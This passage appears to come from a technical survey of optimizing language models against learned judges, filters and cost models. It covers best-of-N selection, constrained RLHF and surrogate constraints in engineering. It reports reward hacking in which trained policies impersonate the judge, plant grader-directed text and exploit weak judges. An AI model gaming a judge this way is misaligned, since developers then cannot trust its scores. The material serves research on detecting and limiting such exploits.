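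The experiments with language models used 714 harmful or adversarial prompts from three public collections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It served as a hard constraint, accepting only responses it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted responses, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench project served as a proxy for the true standard.

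An unsafe response can win either because every accepted response in the batch is unsafe or because the best unsafe response outscores the best safe one. The table reports these separately and includes two variations, one with a different reward model (Skywork) and one with a different filter (ShieldGemma). All percentages exclude cases in which no response passed.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe picks, N = 1 | Unsafe picks, N = 256 | Of these: no safe response passed | Of these: unsafe outscored safe |
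|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Beaver, drawing more responses made unsafe picks about 1.5 times as common. The extra draws nearly always supplied a safe response that passed, but the reward model often scored an unsafe one higher. With ShieldGemma as the filter, an unsafe response scored highest in 35% of the cases where both safe and unsafe responses were present.

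Replacing Beaver with Skywork reversed the trend, although the responses, the filter's verdicts and the safety labels were the same. Among accepted responses, the highest Beaver scores went more often to unsafe ones, while the highest Skywork scores went more often to safe ones. This is strong evidence that the rate at which a filter accepts unsafe responses doesn't determine how often a second optimizer selects them. With Skywork, best-of-N was even safer than constrained pessimistic sampling, producing 6.8% unsafe responses against 8.7%.

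Wachi and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to grade the chosen responses for safety and usefulness together. With Beaver, those grades fell as N grew while the Beaver scores rose, which shows overoptimization among accepted responses.

The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is real but modest, and far below the near-certainty of the toy problem. N may have been too small, or the condition for certainty may hold for only a few prompts. The HarmBench classifier is also a language model that makes errors, so the exact rates are less trustworthy than the comparison between reward models. Neither the theory nor the tests cover a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such a search would amplify the filter's errors more.

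*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. A verifier predicts whether each candidate action is safe and how much it advances the task. "Safety-first selection" discards the actions predicted to be unsafe and returns the one with the highest task score among the rest. It picked more unsafe actions as the number of candidates grew, up to 75, and the verifier had wrongly predicted all of them to be safe.

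The paper compares this gate with weighted selection, which combines the safety prediction and the task score in one total, much like a fixed penalty. Weighted selection can pick an action predicted unsafe if its task score is high enough, but the gate cannot. If weighted selection picks an action predicted safe, that action must have the highest task score among all actions predicted safe, so the gate would pick it too. When a developer chooses from a fixed batch, switching from a penalty to a gate therefore removes only the unsafe actions that the verifier flagged but weighted selection still picked. It removes none of the penalty's false acceptances, which are unsafe actions that the verifier predicted safe.

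### Learned constraints in engineering

Engineers often optimize under a constraint that is too slow or expensive to check directly. They train a model, called a surrogate, to predict the constraint, and search for the cheapest design that the surrogate accepts. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the water network of Hanoi. In the water network, a design that the surrogate accepts may leave a junction with too little pressure.

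These surrogates are formulas or small neural networks that take five to eight numbers as input, not language model judges. A numerical solver also searches those inputs far more thoroughly than best-of-N searches possible texts. The error rates therefore don't indicate how often a judge would fail. An error rate measured on random inputs does not limit the error rate among inputs that an optimizer has selected, and this step of the argument also applies to judges.

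A common way to allow for a surrogate's errors is to add a safety margin. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that compares the surrogate's predictions with the truth on a random sample and sets a margin large enough to cover, say, 90% of the errors. In the medical example, with a one-point margin, an answer counts as covered if the judge's grade is no more than one point above its true grade. A developer who finds that 90% of random answers are covered might raise the gate from 7 to 8.

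The margins that Thind and colleagues tested covered random inputs about as well as intended, with coverage between 89.5% and 99% in all 30 runs of one experiment. But coverage of the designs that the solver returned fell below 90% in 26 of those runs, and to 17% in the worst. In a separate test on all three engineering problems, adding the margin only slightly reduced how often returned designs violated the true constraint, from 49% to 48.5% for the reactor, from 37% to 35% for the plant and from 51% to 48.5% for the water network.

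### The unit-square example

Thind and colleagues use a simple example to prove that this can happen. A design is a point (*u*, *v*), with *u* and *v* each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is *u* + *v* − 1 ≤ 0. The surrogate leaves out *u* and requires only *v* − 1 ≤ 0, so its error at any point is exactly *u*.

If points are spread evenly over the square, a margin of 0.8 covers 80% of them, namely those with *u* up to 0.8. The constraint with the margin is *v* − 1 + 0.8 ≤ 0, or *v* ≤ 0.2. The solver minimizes a cost of β*u* − *v*, where the number β varies from one problem to the next. A higher *v* always lowers the cost, so the solver raises *v* until the constraint stops it at 0.2. It then moves along that line to whichever end has the lower cost:

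- If β is positive, the solver returns *u* = 0 and *v* = 0.2. The true constraint is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the design is acceptable.
- If β is negative, the solver returns *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.2. The true constraint is 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the design violates it.

The share of returned designs that violate the constraint therefore equals the share of problems with a negative β, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. The size of the margin does not affect this share. The table shows what happens when β is negative.

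| Margin | Random points that pass | Violations among random points that pass | Violations among returned designs | Size of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 100% | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 100% | 0.05 |

The gate improves by the usual measures as the margin grows. At 0.95, its acceptance precision on random points is 97.5%, but every design the solver returns is a false acceptance. The larger margin makes each violation smaller, which helps if small violations do little harm, but not if the true standard is strictly pass or fail.

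The solver ends up on the boundary because the objective conflicts with the constraint. As long as there is room to raise *v*, a cheaper design exists, so no point inside the allowed region can be the best. This would apply to the medical example only if readability conflicted with soundness. If simplifying an answer tended to lower its medical grade, the most readable accepted answers would cluster just above 7, where a small overestimate by the judge is enough to admit an answer that should fail. If more readable answers tended to be medically sounder, nothing would push the search toward the threshold.

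Closeness to the boundary is only part of the explanation. Thind and colleagues also collected random points that lay as close to the boundary as the returned designs. In almost every run that allowed a comparison, the margin's coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher for these random points than for the returned designs. The solver had found the parts of the boundary where the surrogate was too lenient, as it does in the square when β is negative. Adding a growing penalty that pulled the solver toward a safe interior point raised coverage of the returned designs to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

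Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion about this kind of margin. They proved that a returned design meets the true constraint with at least the intended probability, and in their own tests on the methane reactor, at least 90% of designs did. But the proof assumes that, among designs that truly meet the constraint, passing the surrogate's test is unrelated to whether the margin covers the surrogate's error. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if the surrogate disproportionately accepts designs where the margin often doesn't cover its error.

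Thind and colleagues found that the result depends on the surrogate. For the reactor, the type of margin that Ovalle and colleagues proposed covered 94–100% of returned designs in four of five runs when the surrogate was a formula, but far fewer when it was a neural network. Ovalle and colleagues' optimistic result may therefore be correct for the surrogates they used but not guaranteed for others.

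### Calibrating on the outputs that the optimizer returns

The most direct remedy is to measure errors on the designs the search returns. Thind and colleagues run the complete search on a fresh set of problems and check every returned design against the true constraint. They certify a margin if there are few enough violations to conclude, with high confidence, that the true violation rate is at most the target.

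In their experiments, the target violation rate was 12%, but they allowed at most 19 violations in 300 problems, or about 6%. The stricter limit allows for chance and for testing 40 margins at once. They then tried 30 of the margins on new problems. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, while the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%.

The remedy needs access to the true standard, at least for a sample. At each cost level, Thind and colleagues ran the expensive check 1,500 times to choose the shape of the margin and another 300 times to certify it. The certificate applies only to the solver and mix of problems it was based on. A solver that searches more thoroughly may return different designs, so it needs a new certificate.

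Thind and colleagues prove that a simpler method, keeping the random sample and giving more weight to inputs that the optimizer is likely to return, fails whenever the solver lands exactly on the boundary. A random sample almost never contains a boundary point, so there is nothing to give extra weight to. For language models with best-of-N sampling, the correct weights do exist, because best-of-N makes any text at most N times as common as before. But if the texts that matter occur once in 10,000 draws, a developer would need tens of thousands of labelled samples to estimate their effect.

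Calibrating on returned outputs should transfer to judges more easily than the other methods here, because it makes no assumptions about how the gate or the search works. A developer who plans to use a gate plus best-of-64 could run that procedure on 300 new questions and have doctors check the 300 answers it returns. Checking 300 random accepted answers would take as much work and could miss the problem entirely. The developer would need to repeat the check after changing N or the readability score, or after training the policy further. If another language model replaced the doctors, the certificate would be only as reliable as that model's verdicts.

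### Trust regions

A trust region restricts the search to inputs that resemble the surrogate's training data. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, argue that optimal solutions tend to lie at the extremes of the allowed region, where a learned model has seen little data and is less accurate. They therefore allow only points in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training examples.

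They tested this by designing cheap food baskets for the World Food Programme, with a learned constraint on how palatable each basket is. On ordinary validation data, one surrogate had a typical error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the baskets that the solver returned, its typical error was 0.5, which makes the prediction nearly worthless. The trust region reduced this error to 0.13 but increased the average solving time from half a second to a minute.

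The convex hull can include large gaps between clusters of data, where the surrogate is no more reliable than it is outside the hull. Maragno and colleagues suggest using a separate hull for each cluster. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) compared several alternatives to the convex hull on problems with a learned objective. The best was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits separate it from the rest. On average it closed 73% of the gap between the unrestricted solution and the true optimum, compared with 44% for the convex hull. They had centred the training data on the true optimum in these tests, which favours any method that stays close to the data.

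A trust region helps when the surrogate's errors come from extrapolation. It does not help in the unit square, where the surrogate can be wrong at the corner the solver picks even when training points fill the square. In the engineering tests by Thind and colleagues, a convex hull left between 4.5% and 31.5% of reactor designs in violation. At the most expensive settings available for comparison, a margin fitted to errors on returned designs produced fewer violations in 24 of 30 cases, usually at a lower cost.

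Applying a trust region to a judge would require a way to measure how unusual a text is, such as its distance from known examples in some numerical representation. KL regularization is related, but it keeps outputs close to what the reference model tends to write, and the judge may be wrong about some of those outputs too. As in the square, a search limited to familiar outputs can still find the outputs the judge wrongly accepts that score highest on the other objective.

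## Constraints on average cost in reinforcement learning

Best-of-N and rejection sampling choose among answers that a fixed policy has already written. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, but it can't fully enforce a rule that the policy never write an answer the judge would reject, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every text. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts with such a limit on every response, then replaces it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that all possible responses are safe. Most later work on safety constraints for language models uses the same relaxation.

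### Reward minus a changing price

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards along the way. The constrained version adds one or more costs and limits the expected total of each. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the judge usually assigns a cost to the finished answer. With one cost *c* and a limit *d*, the problem is

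maximize E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

The Lagrangian method turns this into a single formula with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

L = E[r] − λ · (E[c] − d)

Suppose the developer picks the policy to maximize L, while an adversary picks λ to minimize it. If the average cost exceeds *d*, the adversary can push L down without bound by raising λ. If the average cost is below *d*, the adversary does best with λ = 0, and L is the average reward. The best policy against this adversary is therefore the one with the highest average reward among those that meet the limit, which is the solution to the original problem.

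The order of the two choices doesn't matter if the developer can choose any policy at all and at least one has an average cost strictly below *d*. One can then fix λ first and train the policy. Since λ · d is a constant, the policy simply maximizes E[r − λc]. After each round of training, the developer updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ reacts. At the solution,

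λ · (E[c] − d) = 0

Complementary slackness is the condition that either the average cost is exactly at the limit, or λ is zero and the cost has no influence. Economists call λ a shadow price because it is how much the average reward would rise per unit of cost if the limit were slightly looser.

The four answers to a patient's question from the earlier example show how λ works. The cost is 7 minus the judge's grade, so an answer below the old threshold of 7 has a positive cost. The last three columns give readability minus λ times the cost.

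| Answer | Grade | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 | 7.4 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 9 | −2 | 8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| D | 4 | +3 | 10 | 8.8 | 7 |

The unsound answer D is best when λ is below ⅓, B is best between ⅓ and ½, and C is best above that. At each point in training, the policy is therefore optimizing an ordinary reward that includes the judge's grade, weighted by λ. If two of C's nine points come from flattery, as before, then at λ = 1 the flattery raises C's total from 8 to 10, above B's. The constraint removes this incentive only when λ reaches zero, which takes time even after the average cost has fallen below the limit.

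*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also read images, updates the logarithm of λ, so λ can shrink but never reach zero, and the cost penalty never fully disappears. It also estimates the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs, which delays λ's response to changes in cost. The training procedure in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 4, the cost has 80% of the total weight and the reward has 20%, so when a tight constraint raises λ, the policy mainly optimizes the judge's cost.

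### What an average limit allows

Suppose 95% of a policy's outputs have a cost of −0.1 and 5% have a cost of +1. The average cost is 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.045, which satisfies a limit of zero even though 5% of the outputs exceed it. If the judge instead filters every output, an unsound answer gets through only when the judge wrongly accepts it. An average limit can also let through answers that the judge correctly marks as unsound.

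How much "safety compensation", as Peng and colleagues call it, is possible depends on the cost assigned to safe outputs. If safe outputs have a cost of −0.1, up to 9% of outputs can have a cost of +1 before the average exceeds zero. If the policy learns a phrasing that lowers the cost of its safe outputs to −0.5 without making them safer, that share rises to 33%. An exploit that looks harmless because it appears only in safe outputs can therefore allow more unsafe ones.

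The best policy under a limit on average cost may even need some answers that exceed the limit. If the policy can't write answer B, the most readable mixture of A, C and D with an average cost of zero is 60% C and 40% D, so two answers in five would be medically unsound. At the matching multiplier, λ = 0.4, C and D have the same total.

A developer can prevent this trade by assigning a cost of 1 to a failed verdict and 0 to a pass. The average cost is then the share of outputs that fail, and no pass can offset a failure. The training reward becomes r − λ · (1 − G), which is the penalty from the introduction, except that its weight λ changes during training instead of staying fixed. This constraint is much closer to a gate, but a limit of 1% still allows one output in a hundred to fail, and the limit does not address false acceptances.

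### Averages over the course of training

Training may not settle on the best mixture. In the case without B, let η be 0.15 and suppose each update moves the policy entirely to the answer with the highest total. Starting from λ = 0, the policy writes D, and λ rises to 0.45. The policy switches to C, λ falls to 0.15, and the policy returns to D. From then on, λ cycles through five values, and C is best at three of them and D at two. Averaged over the cycle, the policy produces the correct 60/40 mixture, but at any one step it writes only C or only D. A developer who stopped at the wrong step would deploy a model that gives only unsound advice.

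Real policies change more gradually, and KL regularization should dampen these swings, but the problem remains. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out that the usual guarantees cover an average of the policies across training, while developers deploy the last one. The paper shows that the standard updates can spiral away from the solution even in very simple problems. Its method predicts the next gradient before each update to counteract this spiraling. The paper proves that the method's last policy converges to the optimum if training can reach every possible policy. For a neural network, it proves convergence only to a region around the optimum, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

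### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained two models on human judgments rather than using a judge that follows a written rubric. The reward model learned which of two responses people found more helpful, and the cost model learned which they found more harmful. Crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or harmful, and the cost model learned from these labels too, so that a cost of zero would separate safe responses from harmful ones.

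The policy started as Alpaca-7B and went through three rounds of training, each with new human data and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers added prompts on which the previous policy had failed. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Checking the result against human judgment instead of the learned cost is unusual in this literature, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of three rounds of fresh data.

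A more direct comparison tested the changing λ against seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Dai and colleagues found that the changing λ beat them. In theory, the best constrained policy with KL regularization is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight. The advantage may therefore have come from changing λ during training, or from finding a value that the seven weights missed. Either way, the changing λ adjusts how much the learned cost counts and does not correct the cost model's errors.

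### Stopping at the proxy point

A constraint can also limit how far training raises a score. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines a "proxy point" as the score beyond which true quality falls as the score rises. The method raises each score only to its proxy point. In the medical example, this would mean aiming for an average grade of, say, 8 instead of the highest possible grade.

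The researchers tested the idea on GPT-2, a small, old language model, which had to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured word overlap with the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the true standard. When they trained on either reward alone, without KL regularization, this average rose and then fell. The best combination of the two scores differed from the separate proxy points, where the average peaked for each reward alone, because the two rewards are correlated, so a developer can't safely set the target for each judge separately.

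Moskovitz and colleagues compare several kinds of constraint. With a minimum score, the multiplier falls to zero once the policy reaches the target, but training on the other rewards can still raise the score above it. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative and push the score back down. In both versions, the main objective is to stay close to the original model, so only the constraints push the policy away from it.

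The constrained methods improved the evaluation score, but the same score had been used to locate the proxy points, so the improvement was not an independent check. The method also needs the true standard from the start, either to fit a surface to results from several training runs or to search for better targets during a single run.

An average score also doesn't show how reliable the individual scores are. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, separated responses by whether the reward model's training data supported every token in its context. The reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model on 75.91% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.10% when they didn't. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. Two policies could therefore reach the same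 average score even if the reward model can assess one policy's responses but does little better than chance on the other's. The paper's method penalizes unsupported tokens directly, and it prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives in the paper's tests.

### High-confidence constraints

An average cost measured on a sample may meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. During training, they add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, which makes the constraint stricter than necessary. They then run the trained policy on prompts that they held back and calculate an upper confidence bound:

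upper bound = sample mean + t · (sample standard deviation) / √m

Here *m* is the number of held-out responses, and *t* depends on the permitted chance of error, δ. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. The chance of returning a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is provably at most δ, assuming that the sample mean follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones.

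This guarantee covers only the average cost, so the policy with 5% violations passes. Its costs have a standard deviation of about 0.24. With 1,000 held-out responses and δ = 10%, the upper bound on its average cost is about −0.045 + 0.010 = −0.035. More test data would make the developer more confident that the average is below zero, but one response in twenty would still be a violation.

The expected cost in the theorem is also the learned cost, so a harmful response that the cost model rates as safe lowers the average and helps the policy meet the constraint. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to set the zero point, but this method trains the cost model only on comparisons between responses. These comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. An average below zero therefore does not correspond to any fixed share of harmful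 responses.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and δ = 10%, the algorithm never returned a policy that broke the limit. This supports the theorem, because if the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 trials would be only 4%. In another test, with one trial per limit, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the method met all five limits from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Both tests measured success with the learned cost.

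As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts for harmlessness. It rated the high-confidence model better in 46% of comparisons, the Safe RLHF model better in 29%, and the rest as ties. This suggests that the stricter constraint had some real benefit. But these comparisons don't show how many responses are harmful, so they can't test whether the guarantee holds for actual harm.

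### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and apply it only to the excess over the limit:

maximize E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − d, 0)

The penalty depends on the average cost, not on whether each output fails. While the average is within the limit, the cost has no effect on training. Once the average exceeds the limit, the policy trains on r − λc, which applies the full penalty even to outputs that are already safe. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample.

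The method's guarantee follows from a short argument. Let *v* be the amount by which the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty, so the violating policy can only win if its extra reward is at least λ · v. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the extra reward can't exceed R_max, so

v ≤ R_max / λ

To keep the violation below ε, the developer needs λ ≥ R_max/ε. With rewards up to 10 and a permitted violation of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. The published theorem uses this weight but also allows rewards as low as −R_max, and the argument then needs a weight twice as large. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment, without reference to R_max. The bound also assumes that training finds the best policy and, like the high-confidence theorem, applies only to the learned cost.

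Their cost model is more like a judge than the earlier ones. It is Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, with its last layers retrained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. It gives each response a cost between 0 and 1. Because costs can't be negative, there is a limit to how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average. If the average is 0.05, at most 10% of responses can cost 0.5 or more.

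Human experts then checked responses to 1,000 prompts. The cost model passed 898 responses from the policy trained against it, and the experts judged 842 of these safe, an acceptance precision of 93.8%. Precision was 90.8% for responses from a Safe RLHF model, which had not trained against this cost model. It's mildly reassuring that precision didn't fall under optimization, but precision also rises when a policy writes fewer unsafe responses. We can't tell whether unsafe responses became more likely to pass, because the reported human verdicts cover only responses that passed.

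In a separate human comparison on 1,172 prompts, the new model had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. This is good evidence that the complete system was better by the evaluators' standards, but it doesn't show that the fixed penalty was responsible, because the researchers also replaced the cost model.

On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new model gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. This result is more dramatic but less reliable, because the new system's own cost model judged the responses. That favours the new model, which was trained against the same cost model.

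### Choosing the price without training

Best-of-N selection can use the same multiplier λ without changing the policy's weights. Chittepu and colleagues (2026) derive this approach from the constrained problem with KL regularization. For a fixed λ, the best policy has the same exponential form as in ordinary KL-regularized training, with r − λc as the reward. They prove that this policy's expected cost never rises as λ increases. A developer can therefore sample responses to a small set of calibration prompts, estimate the expected cost for different values of λ, and use binary search to find the λ at which that cost reaches the limit. Best-of-N then ranks responses by r − λc.

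For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search selected λ = 0.6. Lower values led to costs above the limit, while higher values met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. A larger Llama model and a Qwen model showed the same pattern, which confirms that the calibration works for the learned cost. As with any penalty, the winning response can still have a high cost.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses' helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and the ratings were nearly the same at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. They attribute this to the evaluator. GPT-4o-mini's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models used for evaluation, so it may have been rating general quality twice. That is plausible, but another possibility is that the changes in learned cost made little difference to actual harm. The evaluation cost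 model came from the Safe RLHF project, whose researchers had also helped build the dataset behind the cost model being tested, so the two models could make the same mistakes. Human labels would be needed to decide between the explanations.

### A guarantee about the true cost

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) proves a result about the true cost instead of the learned one. Its algorithm samples responses from the current policy and asks people several times whether each one is safe. It converts the share of "unsafe" answers for each response into an estimated cost, then uses the average of these costs to update λ. If the policy moves toward responses that a learned cost model would underrate, the human labels reveal this and λ rises. This resembles the remedy for engineering surrogates, which was to measure errors on the designs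 that the solver returns.

The bound on the violation shrinks with more training rounds and more human labels, but it depends on how well the original comparison data cover the responses the trained policies produce. The bound assumes that people's answers follow a particular probability formula based on the true cost, and it limits only the average cost. The algorithm ends by picking one of the policies from training at random, because the proof covers their average performance, not that of the last one.

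The guarantee for the true cost depends on collecting human answers throughout training. This is expensive, so Du and colleagues left it out of their experiments. They tested one version with a fixed λ and another that updated λ with a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. They evaluated the results with another cost model from that project and with GPT-4.

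## Training experiments in which the judge's score is the reward

Before training a policy on a judge's grades, a developer can test the judge's robustness. The usual test counts how many answers the judge accepts from a fixed set of bad ones, such as wrong solutions or meaningless text. This takes little compute and finds real weaknesses, but it can't show which of them a policy will exploit. Training can only reinforce answers the policy writes, and the policy may never write the ones in the test.

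*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a case in which such a test was misleading. One judge often failed robustness tests, but the policy trained against it did not exploit it. A policy trained against a more accurate, fine-tuned version of that judge did. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge assessed 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted one kind of meaningless answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

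### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues predict exploits with a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of the starting policy's answers that contain the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Exposure is the expected number of times per step that training rewards the flaw. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The first flaw should therefore spread sooner, even though the judge catches it more reliably.

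The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps. The judge saw the correct answer, and its yes/no verdict was the only reward. A rule-based answer checker provided the ground truth. The researchers looked for 14 known flaws, including strings of symbols, bare claims to be correct and text addressed to the grader. Without prompting from the fine-tuning data, the policy produced these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In the main runs, the judge rewarded at least 234 flawed answers before any exploit appeared. If the policy's initial rate never grew, even a judge that accepted every flawed answer would need over 8,000 steps to reward that many. The researchers therefore planted the flaws in the fine-tuning data at different rates.

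In 12 of the 36 main runs, the share of test answers that were wrong, contained a given flaw and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points. The first flaw to reach that threshold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two flaws, one that the policy wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Exposure predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all six.

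Exposure was less impressive at predicting whether the policy would exploit a flaw at all. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 97% of the time, but the judge's acceptance rate alone did so 94% of the time. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A yes/no reward is already close to a gate, yet the policy still learned to exploit it, as the mathematics of repeated selection predicts. Repeated selection also explains why exposure predicts only the first exploit. A type of answer becomes more common when the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. At first the average acceptance rate is low, and the flaw that collects the most rewards spreads fastest. Once that flaw appears in most of the policy's output, the average approaches the flaw's acceptance rate, and only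 a flaw that the judge accepts more often can displace it. The second flaw displaced the first in three of the four two-flaw runs in which the first exploit had the lower acceptance rate.

The difficulty of the problems mattered too. Under GRPO with eight answers per problem, if the judge accepts a share *q* of them, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.9. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7. A flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns far more than the average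 reward when honest attempts usually fail, but slightly less than average when most of them pass.

This audit covers only flaws that somebody has already listed. The researchers had to plant them and trained only one small policy. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, may find flaws that are not on the list.

### Judge capability and the policy–judge gap

Exploits may be more of a problem when the policy is more capable than its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) created this situation with competition-style mathematics problems, using a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the policy and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not see the correct answers. It gave eight yes/no verdicts on each solution, and the share of yes verdicts served as a graded reward.

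The judge's score rose throughout training, while accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the reward came from an answer key instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy exploited the judge faster when the researchers weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, and also when they asked it to compare two solutions instead of assessing one at a time.

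Kenton and colleagues slowed this down by training the policy to criticize solutions as well as write them. In this debate set-up, the judge reads a solution and a critique before voting, and the critic's reward is one minus the solver's. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, and accuracy largely held as training continued. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words.

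These results have two possible explanations, because weakening a judge both lowers its capability and widens the gap between it and the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing two policies with judges of different sizes. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 150 to 250 steps on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The judge was asked whether each solution was correct, without being shown the correct answer. The reward was graded, based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's answer.

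The table shows some of the pairings, with an answer key as a control. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Judge's AUC at the start | Accuracy, step 0 to 150 | Answers the judge accepts, step 0 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
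| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| 0.5B | Answer key | – | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Answer key | – | 61% → 65% | – |

Better judges limited the damage, but none of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. For the larger policy, the judges seem to be the cause, because training on the answer key instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points in a test on 500 problems. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the answer key, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy may be due more to the short training than to the judges.

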